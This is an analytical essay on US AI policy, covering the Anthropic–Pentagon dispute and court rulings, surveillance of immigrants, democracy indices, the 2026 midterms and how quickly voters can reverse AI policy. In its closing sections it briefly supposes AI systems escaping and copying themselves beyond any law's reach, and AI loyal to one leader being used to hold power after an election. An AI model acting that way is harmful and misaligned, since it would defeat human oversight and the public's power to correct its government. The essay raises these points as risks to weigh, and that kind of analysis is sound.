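Davidson and his co-authors want developers to train models to refuse to help with a power grab, and they want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. In early 2026 the Pentagon had a dispute with a supplier that wanted to limit what the military could do with its model.

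### How Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024. The Pentagon granted the company a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms let the military use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive hacking, but prohibited the mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare". According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic couldn't see how the military used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing these limits.

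In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Amodei wrote to the Pentagon that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law "was not written to address", and that Claude wasn't reliable enough to control weapons by itself. He offered to help the military move to another supplier if it preferred one.

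Secretary of War Pete Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company three days to accept. Otherwise he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems. Alternatively, he might treat Claude as indispensable rather than as a danger to national security, and use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply it without restrictions.

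Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next day President Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, including activity unrelated to defence. The formal supply chain risk designation followed on March 3. Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026) describes it as the first applied to an American company.

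The day after the designation, Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had written the case for it, emailed Amodei about a new contract and said, "I think we are very close here." They did not reach a deal. Anthropic sued on March 9 in two courts, because the Pentagon had acted under two laws. The company estimated that the measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue.

### The California ruling

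Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures 27 days after Trump's post, on March 26. On August 27 she ruled for Anthropic on nearly everything. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for protected speech, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand.

Her reasoning about motive relied largely on the government's own words. In a four-page memorandum, Michael wrote that the risk from Anthropic had grown partly because the company was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". He wrote the memorandum one business day after Hegseth announced the result. Pentagon rules assign such assessments to the under secretary for intelligence, not to the official negotiating the contract.

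The government's technical argument also changed during the lawsuit. Michael first warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off in the middle of an operation. Anthropic showed that it couldn't reach or alter a model once the military had installed it, and the government offered no evidence against this. Its lawyers then argued that Anthropic might tamper with a future version. Lin replied that the Pentagon tests each version before using it. She also noted that other agencies had begun working with Anthropic on its Mythos model that spring, which made little sense if they thought the company would sabotage its models.

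Lin did not order the military to keep buying Claude. It could choose another supplier, as long as it did so lawfully.

### The appeals court ruling

The second case went directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, which has exclusive authority over designations under a 2018 supply-chain law. On September 25 the court upheld the designation, two to one.

The 2018 law is broader than the one in California. Judge Gregory Katsas read it to cover the risk that "any person" might manipulate a product so that it stops working, whatever the motive. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes him as having "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's noble intentions, but he thought they didn't matter. He accepted that Anthropic had no kill switch, but the Pentagon would eventually need newer versions of Claude, and Anthropic would decide how to train them.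 *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) adds that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. At least one of these cases looks less alarming in Lin's account, in which a health agency had been using the ordinary commercial version and Anthropic helped fix the problem.

| | California, August 27 | Washington, September 25 |
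|---|---|---|
| Who counts as a risk? | An adversary who might sabotage a system | Anyone who might stop a product from working |
| Does motive matter? | Yes | No |
| Why did the Pentagon act? | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Did Anthropic get a fair hearing? | No | Yes, though it came afterwards |
| Result | Designation set aside | Designation upheld |

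The two courts disagree most about why the Pentagon acted. Lin's account is more convincing on the government-wide ban and the boycott, because a dispute over a military contract doesn't explain why the housing finance agency had to stop using Claude. Katsas was reviewing a narrower measure, which a refused contract term could plausibly explain. His majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the other law.

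Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the 2018 law was about deception and sabotage, not a supplier's "honest and upfront" limits on the use of its product. She also pointed out that any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept Hegseth's terms or risk the same label.

Her warning applies to more than contracts. If a developer can count as a supply-chain risk for training its model to refuse certain tasks, it might also count as one for training the model to refuse to help with a coup. The Pentagon would presumably answer that it asks only for lawful uses, and a coup isn't lawful. But an AI system that won't break the law has to judge for itself what the law is, and under this ruling the government could treat that judgment as a supply-chain risk.

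### Who should set the limits?

The Pentagon has a good argument about democracy, since voters elected Trump and not Amodei. A company that can veto military operations also has power without much accountability, and pluralism shouldn't be used to defend private vetoes just because they restrain a president. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, makes a practical version of this argument for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports Trump's policies. He grants that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but thinks Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a critical supplier reserves control over lawful uses.

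This is a reason to find another supplier, but it doesn't justify telling every military contractor to stop dealing with Anthropic. According to Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026), Anthropic's lawyer said at the May hearing that the government could simply not buy the product. Just Security similarly argues that courts should defer to the Pentagon when it judges a model unsuitable for sensitive work, but not when it uses the supply-risk label to punish advocacy.

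An "all lawful uses" standard also protects the public only as far as existing law does, and Amodei complained that existing law doesn't anticipate AI. Neither court had to decide how much surveillance the law allows. If Congress wrote Anthropic's two restrictions into law, they would no longer depend on a company insisting on them, and a president couldn't remove them by changing suppliers.

### Which checks worked?

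The courts gave Anthropic real protection. Lin's first order came within a month, and the company kept most of its business and went on criticising the government. By contrast, no Chinese company could expect to sue the army and win. In 2020, days after Jack Ma criticised China's financial regulators, they halted the stock-market debut of his company Ant Group, and he largely disappeared from public view for months.

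But the courts were weakest on military uses, where abuse could do the most damage. In April the appeals court refused to suspend the designation while it heard the case. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed the harm to Anthropic, a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", against the dangers of judges managing military technology during a conflict. Judges in most democracies defer to the military in wartime, so a government that wanted to abuse AI would have a reason to describe it as national security.

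Many in civil society supported Anthropic in court. Those who filed outside briefs supporting the company included 149 former judges, retired military officers, the American Civil Liberties Union, the libertarian Cato Institute and a group of Catholic theologians. Employees of OpenAI and Google also filed one in a personal capacity.

Their employers were a weaker check. Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had other suppliers that had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon on the day Hegseth cut ties with Anthropic. Competition protects the public when it lets a customer leave a bad supplier, but it also helps a government that wants fewer restrictions find a supplier that will agree.

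Congress did very little. The law used in the California case requires the Pentagon to explain to congressional committees why milder measures wouldn't work. Hegseth's letters to the committees left out that explanation, and Congress did not ask for more.

The dispute remains unresolved in December 2026. The designation under the 2018 law stands, while Lin's ruling blocks the other designation, the government-wide ban and the boycott. Axios expected the government to appeal Lin's ruling (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court in Washington to rehear its case, arguing that the panel's ruling gives Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse predicted that it would probably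 agree (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). The full court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

### Rules for the government's own AI

Civilian agencies have more detailed rules than the Pentagon. In 2024 Biden's budget office told them to test AI systems that could affect people's rights or safety, monitor them, and stop using any that fell short. Trump's budget office replaced those instructions in April 2025 but kept several of them. For "high-impact" AI, meaning systems that are a main basis for decisions with serious effects on people, agencies must still test the systems before use, assess their impact, keep a human in charge and offer a way to appeal. They had a year to comply.

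The new version dropped Biden's requirements that agencies look for and reduce discrimination, tell people when AI had contributed to a decision against them, and let them opt out where practicable. Both versions allow waivers and exempt national security systems, and both are instructions from the executive branch to itself. They guard against careless officials much better than against a president who wants to abuse AI.

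Under Trump's order on "woke AI", language models that agencies buy must meet two standards, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality", and a company that breaches its contract may have to pay for removing its model. The order is much milder than China's political tests, and a company can partly satisfy it by disclosing the instructions it gives its model. The danger is that the administration decides what counts as ideology. Trump called Anthropic "woke" over its limits on surveillance and weapons, which are unrelated to the diversity policies that the order criticizes.

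### Surveillance and immigration

The clearest documented uses of AI and related technology against individuals involve immigrants. In April 2025 Immigration and Customs Enforcement agreed to pay the data company Palantir about $30 million for ImmigrationOS, software that helps officers choose whom to deport and track who has left. 404 Media reported that year that immigration officers were using a phone app, Mobile Fortify, to identify people by their faces, and that people could not decline a scan, according to an internal document. Axios reported in March 2025 that the State Department was using AI to search the social media accounts of tens of thousands of student visa holders for apparent support for Hamas.

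Enforcing immigration law isn't an abuse in itself, and other democracies use similar tools. Searching for opinions is harder to defend. It resembles the social media monitoring that OpenAI found Chinese users trying to build, though the American programme could lead to people losing their visas, whereas the Chinese state can imprison critics. In September 2025 William Young, a federal judge in Boston, ruled that the administration had violated the First Amendment by targeting non-citizens for deportation over pro-Palestinian speech. He held that non-citizens lawfully in the country have the same freedom of speech as citizens.

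His ruling partly answers a forum poster's question about what American AI would mean for a foreigner. Foreigners living in the United States can sue and sometimes win, but usually only after the government has acted, and those living abroad have much less protection. Even Anthropic's terms prohibited mass surveillance only of Americans.

### How far American democracy has declined

Two organisations publish the best-known annual scores of democracy and freedom. V-Dem, a research institute in Sweden, asks several experts on each country to answer questions, then uses a statistical model to adjust for differences in how strictly they score. Its liberal democracy index runs from 0 to 1 and combines the quality of elections with limits on the executive, such as independent courts and an assertive legislature. Freedom House, an American non-profit, has analysts award up to four points on each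 of 25 questions, 10 about political rights and 15 about civil liberties, for a maximum of 100.

| | V-Dem (0 to 1) | Freedom House (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | about 0.75 | 84 |
| United States, 2025 | about 0.57 | 81 |
| China, 2025 | about 0.04 | 9 |

V-Dem found that the United States fell from 20th to 51st of 179 countries in one year and no longer counts as a liberal democracy. Limits on the executive weakened sharply, while the score for elections barely changed. Freedom House recorded a much smaller decline and still rates the country "Free".

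The two scores differ partly because they measure different things. V-Dem's index gives a lot of weight to limits on the executive, which also matter most for preventing abuse of AI. But both scores rely on judgment, and experts who dislike a president may rate his country too harshly. The political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng have argued that objective indicators, such as how often incumbents lose elections, show less democratic decline around the world than expert ratings do. The scores in the table don't cover 2026, so they don't reflect the Pentagon dispute.

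### The direction or the gap?

By either measure, the United States is still far more democratic than China. That gap matters more to the question of which government would abuse a powerful AI less if it had one today, and it clearly favours the United States. Critics who treat the two systems as equivalent are wrong on this question.

But the argument for an American lead is about the next few years, so the trend matters too. On V-Dem's index, the gap between the two countries shrank by a quarter in one year, from 0.71 to 0.53. Another three years at that pace would close it, but that is very unlikely because declines seldom continue at a constant rate and courts and voters push back. On Freedom House's scale, the gap shrank by only 4%. Anthropic expects transformative AI by 2028, and a lead of 12 to 24 months would belong to whatever kind of government the United States has then.

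The indices may also overstate how much protection Americans would have against abuse of AI in particular. They average over many institutions, but in the Pentagon case judges deferred, Congress stayed quiet and a competitor stepped in. The indices also can't measure how much those institutions depend on people whom AI might replace. China has fewer protections to lose, but AI could make its government more repressive too, by helping it watch more people with fewer officials.

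The premise that the US government would abuse AI less than China's therefore still holds, but the margin is smaller than in 2024 and less certain to last. Washington could strengthen the premise without giving up any of its lead in AI, for example by passing a law against using AI for the mass surveillance of Americans, which wouldn't delay the training of new models.

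## Can American voters reverse the policy in time?

Supporters of American AI leadership can concede that current US policy is careless but argue that it is temporary. American voters can replace a government that handles AI badly, and its successor can change course, but nobody can vote out the Chinese Communist Party. Because a lead in AI might shape the world for decades, they would say, a lasting difference between the two political systems should count for much more than one administration's two-year record. Aschenbrenner made a similar argument when he put his trust in systems that correct their mistakes.

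The argument that voters can reverse a bad policy is strong when the policy does its damage slowly. A bad tariff costs money until somebody repeals it, and then most of the damage stops. With AI, voters have to correct the policy before dangerous systems arrive, so it matters how quickly American voters can change it and how long they have.

### Cautious policy is temporary too

Biden's 2023 order on AI safety lasted less than 15 months before Trump revoked it with one signature on his first day back in office. If a more cautious president restored it in January 2029, a later one could revoke it again in January 2033. The lead-time argument depends on the United States being careful when its companies are building the most dangerous systems. A country that alternates between careful and careless presidents may have a careless one at that time. Anyone who dismisses the present record as temporary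 cannot consistently expect the next president's safety rules to last.

Laws are harder to undo than executive orders, because repealing a law takes both chambers of Congress and usually the president's signature. That would protect a good safety law from a careless president, but it would also protect a bad law, such as one that blocked state rules without replacing them.

### What voters say they want

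Most Americans want more caution than their government requires. In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, 64% of adults said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). About eight in ten thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control. Slightly under half said the same about competing with China, which officials often cite as a reason to reject regulation. Sixty-seven percent disapproved of Trump's handling of AI.

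Other polls have had similar results. In one, more than 70% of voters in Iowa and Ohio backed AI safety measures (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI safety measures win over 70% of voters in Iowa and Ohio*). The Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns for such measures, says its own polling found that 81% of voters wanted candidates who support AI safety.

But polls record what people agree with when asked. Few people in the AP-NORC poll thought either party was better at handling AI, so a voter who wanted stricter rules had no obvious party to choose.

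### The midterms

On November 3, 2026, Democrats won both chambers of Congress. *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats* (Mesa, 2026) reports that they took seven Senate seats from Republicans, giving them at least 54 of 100, and that the Associated Press estimated they would finish with about 255 of the 435 House seats. Voters had many reasons to be unhappy with Trump, so the result doesn't show what they think about frontier models.

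Voters' clearest message on AI was about data centres. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that they sided against the industry in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, and that opposition to data centres helped shape some of the main races. People mostly object to higher electricity bills, water use and pollution. Chuck Schumer, who is likely to lead the new Senate majority, has named energy costs as one of his priorities. Congress could therefore do what voters want and still do little about dangerous models. Limits on data centres might even shorten the American lead without making any company test its models more carefully.

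### Did industry money protect the policy?

Super PACs, political funds that can spend unlimited amounts as long as they don't coordinate with candidates, tried to influence who would write the rules. Those focused on AI spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Among them, Leading the Future wants light regulation and a federal law that overrides state laws, while Public First, which has a lot of money from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards.

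Leading the Future and Public First had their biggest fight in a New York Democratic primary in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who co-wrote the RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. In South Carolina, groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on the Republican Senate candidate, Darline Graham, who lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". By October, even Sam Altman was saying that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working.

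Some accounts overstate the defeat. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that candidates backed by AI and cryptocurrency super PACs lost nine of the first 12 competitive races decided. But crypto supplied about $170 million of the two industries' $250 million, including $64 million in a single Ohio race, according to *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026). Most Republicans whom Public First backed also lost, in a bad year for Republicans generally.

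So the money didn't stop voters from changing Congress, but it may still influence the people they elected. Leading the Future has just over $20 million left, and its donors could easily replace what it spent. A legislator deciding whether to sponsor a bill doesn't know whom the group will target next.

### What the new Congress can do

The new Congress takes office in January 2027. Regulating AI will be a priority for Democrats, but they face stiff opposition from the White House (McQue, 2026, *Regulating AI will being a top priority for congressional Democrats*). Trump promised before the election to become "Mr. Veto" if his party lost.

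Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, the tactic of blocking a vote by refusing to end debate. With 54 seats, Democrats would need six Republicans to pass a bill, unless they abolished the filibuster, which they could do by themselves. If Trump then vetoed the bill, overriding him would take two-thirds of each chamber, including 13 Republican senators and about 35 Republicans in the House.

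*What Can Congressional Democrats Accomplish While Trump Has a Veto?* (Dorf, 2026), a law professor's analysis, describes the ways around these obstacles. Reconciliation, a special budget procedure, avoids the filibuster but excludes provisions whose effect on the budget is merely incidental. A requirement to test AI models would probably be excluded, although Congress could use the budget to give CAISI more money and staff.

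A bill can also become law without Trump's support. Earlier in 2026 he let a bipartisan housing bill take effect without signing it. Republicans have co-sponsored bills on shutting down or tracking rogue AI systems, and Republican Senator John Kennedy wrote the shutdown bill that the Senate blocked in September. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) expects the veto to push Congress towards light rules, and welcomes that. In *The Power of the Next Congress*, written from the left, Kuttner (2026) thinks Democrats will have far more leverage over a weakened Trump than many commentators believe.

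Ed Mills, an analyst at the investment bank Raymond James, suggests in Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026) that Democrats could add AI rules to bills that Congress has to pass every year. The annual defence bill is one example. Trump vetoed it in December 2020, partly because it didn't repeal a legal protection for social media companies, but Congress overrode him, with 81 votes in the Senate. Mills also thinks a crisis could build enough support to overcome presidential opposition.

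Congress can get information without Trump's consent. Its committees can call AI executives to testify under oath, as Representative Greg Casar wants. Dorf points out that contempt cases against defiant officials would depend on Trump's Justice Department, but that the Senate can go to court on its own to enforce subpoenas against private parties. Congress is therefore better placed to investigate AI companies than to investigate the agencies that are supposed to watch them. Hearings could recover some of the information the government lost when Biden's reporting requirement ended, though committees would learn about most problems only after they occurred.

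State legislatures can pass AI laws without Trump's signature. Trahan (2026), in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, notes that Illinois now requires yearly independent audits of frontier developers and that New York's governor wants to build on the RAISE Act. As a Democratic congresswoman with her own AI bill, Trahan has an interest in describing the election as a mandate. She also writes that the risks "are not waiting for the next election".

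### From "hoax" to "I don't mind guardrails"

Trump's statements changed quickly during the autumn. On September 14 he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press). The same day he posted that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT" (Scribner, 2026, *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs*). Two weeks later he signed the accord with the AI companies.

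Less than a week after the midterms, Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026) reported that Trump had told CBS, "I don't mind guardrails," and that he was open to working on them with Democrats. But he warned that rules could leave the country in "a deep second position" and claimed that China had none. China has had binding AI rules for years, though mostly on other dangers. On November 19, he told Asia-Pacific leaders that he opposed "robust" regulation, though other reports quoted the word as "globalist".

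This is some evidence of responsiveness. The president dismissed the danger in September but was talking about safeguards in November, after accidents, unfriendly polls and a lost election. But his words have changed much more than the law. He has consistently made any safeguard conditional on staying ahead of China, and he hasn't endorsed a binding rule. His task force's report, due early in 2027, will be better evidence than another interview because it has to determine what the federal government is responsible for (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*).

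### Working out the dates

Binding federal rules could come by several routes, on very different dates.

| Route | Earliest likely date | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary bill | Early 2027 | 60 senators, and Trump's signature or inaction |
| A bill passed over a veto | Early 2027 | 13 Republican senators and about 35 House Republicans |
| AI rules in the defence bill | About December 2027 | A president unwilling to veto it, or Republicans willing to override him |
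| An order from a new president | January 20, 2029 | A candidate who wants one wins in November 2028 |
| A law under a new president | Later in 2029 | The same, plus a cooperative Congress |

Rules also take time to have any effect. The Commerce Department took more than ten months after Biden's order just to propose a regulation, so AI rules in the 2027 defence bill might not bind anyone until late 2028.

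Some forecasters expect very capable AI before then. In its November 2026 update, the AI Futures Project gave a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Its forecasters also thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed development a lot. Anthropic expects transformative AI by 2028, when Trump will still be president. Respondents to older, broader surveys expected such AI much later. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023. Together they gave a 10% chance by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2047, that unaided machines would outperform people at every task. Their forecasts predate three years of rapid progress, so the dates are probably too late.

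The chance that the government would use a lead for safety depends on when very capable AI arrives. Suppose, using invented figures, that the chance is 20% if it arrives before January 2029 and 60% if it arrives later, when voters have been able to choose somebody else. The overall chance is the average of the two, weighted by how likely each arrival time is.

| Forecast | Chance that very capable AI arrives before January 2029 | Chance that the government uses the lead for safety |
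|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, high end | At least 65% | At most 34% |
| AI Futures Project, low end | At least 35% | At most 46% |
| 2023 survey of researchers | About 12% | About 55% |
| Certain to arrive later | 0% | 60% |

If the survey's dates are right, the reversibility argument is nearly as good as its supporters think, and the present administration's record lowers the estimate by only five percentage points. If the AI Futures Project's dates are right, the record lowers it by at least 14 to 26 points. The claim that AI will transform the world by 2028 is hard to reconcile with the claim that voters will have time to fix American policy. Many supporters of an American lead make the first claim because it makes the lead seem so urgent.

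The new Congress matters most if the forecasts of an early arrival are right. If Congress had a one-in-four chance of passing effective rules in time for that, the 20% in the example would rise to 30%. The overall chance would then be about 40% at the high end of the AI Futures Project's range and 50% at the low end.

### How China changes course

Autocracies can correct mistakes too, sometimes faster than democracies. For almost three years the Chinese government tried to stamp out every COVID-19 outbreak with mass testing and lockdowns. By the spring of 2022 a more infectious variant had made this extremely costly, and Shanghai spent about two months locked down. The government kept going until late November, when people protested in several cities. On December 7, without needing a legislative debate or risking delay in court, it dropped most of the controls. It reopened the borders a month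 later.

The government had prepared badly. Only about 40% of people over 80 had received a booster vaccine. *Excess All-Cause Mortality in China After Ending the Zero COVID Policy* (Xiao et al., 2023) estimated that there were about 1.9 million excess deaths among people aged 30 or over in the next two months. Official figures were far lower. Xi Jinping, who had just secured a third term as party leader, stayed in power.

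Judging by this record, Chinese leaders could probably halt work on an AI model within days if they became convinced it was dangerous, before Congress could hold hearings. But if Xi were wrong about the danger, voters could not replace him at a scheduled election, and officials who disagreed would have good reason to keep quiet. The protests show that public anger can matter in China, though people took serious risks to express it.

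Because presidential terms are fixed, American voters can eventually reverse a president's mistakes. That is a real advantage over a long period, but a much smaller one over the next two years. Until January 2029, policy in the United States and China depends heavily on whether Trump and Xi change their minds. Trump faces more organised pressure to do so than Xi, from Congress, the states, the courts and his own party's fear of losing again.

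### What a later government couldn't undo

A new president could restore Biden's reporting duty in a day. Other consequences of a careless period would be harder to reverse.

Nobody can recall the weights of a powerful model once a company has published them or a foreign government has stolen them. The chips that Nvidia sold to China in 2026 will keep working there whoever wins the next election. If companies let AI systems design their own successors faster than people can check the results, a later law could stop the next model, but people still wouldn't understand the models already running the companies' research. A system that escaped and copied itself to other computers might be beyond the reach of any law. Elections are also too slow to remedy accidents like the attack on Hugging Face, which was over within three days.

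Abuse of power is a harder case for the reversibility argument, because it could undermine the elections meant to correct it. If a president replaced soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to him, as Davidson and his co-authors fear, he might be able to stay in office after losing an election. The argument assumes that voters will still be able to remove the government, but advanced AI might change that.

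Smaller abuses are easier to reverse in principle. Congress could ban a surveillance programme and order the agency running it to delete the data. But a party that promises to dismantle such a programme while in opposition gains control of it after winning, and may find it useful.
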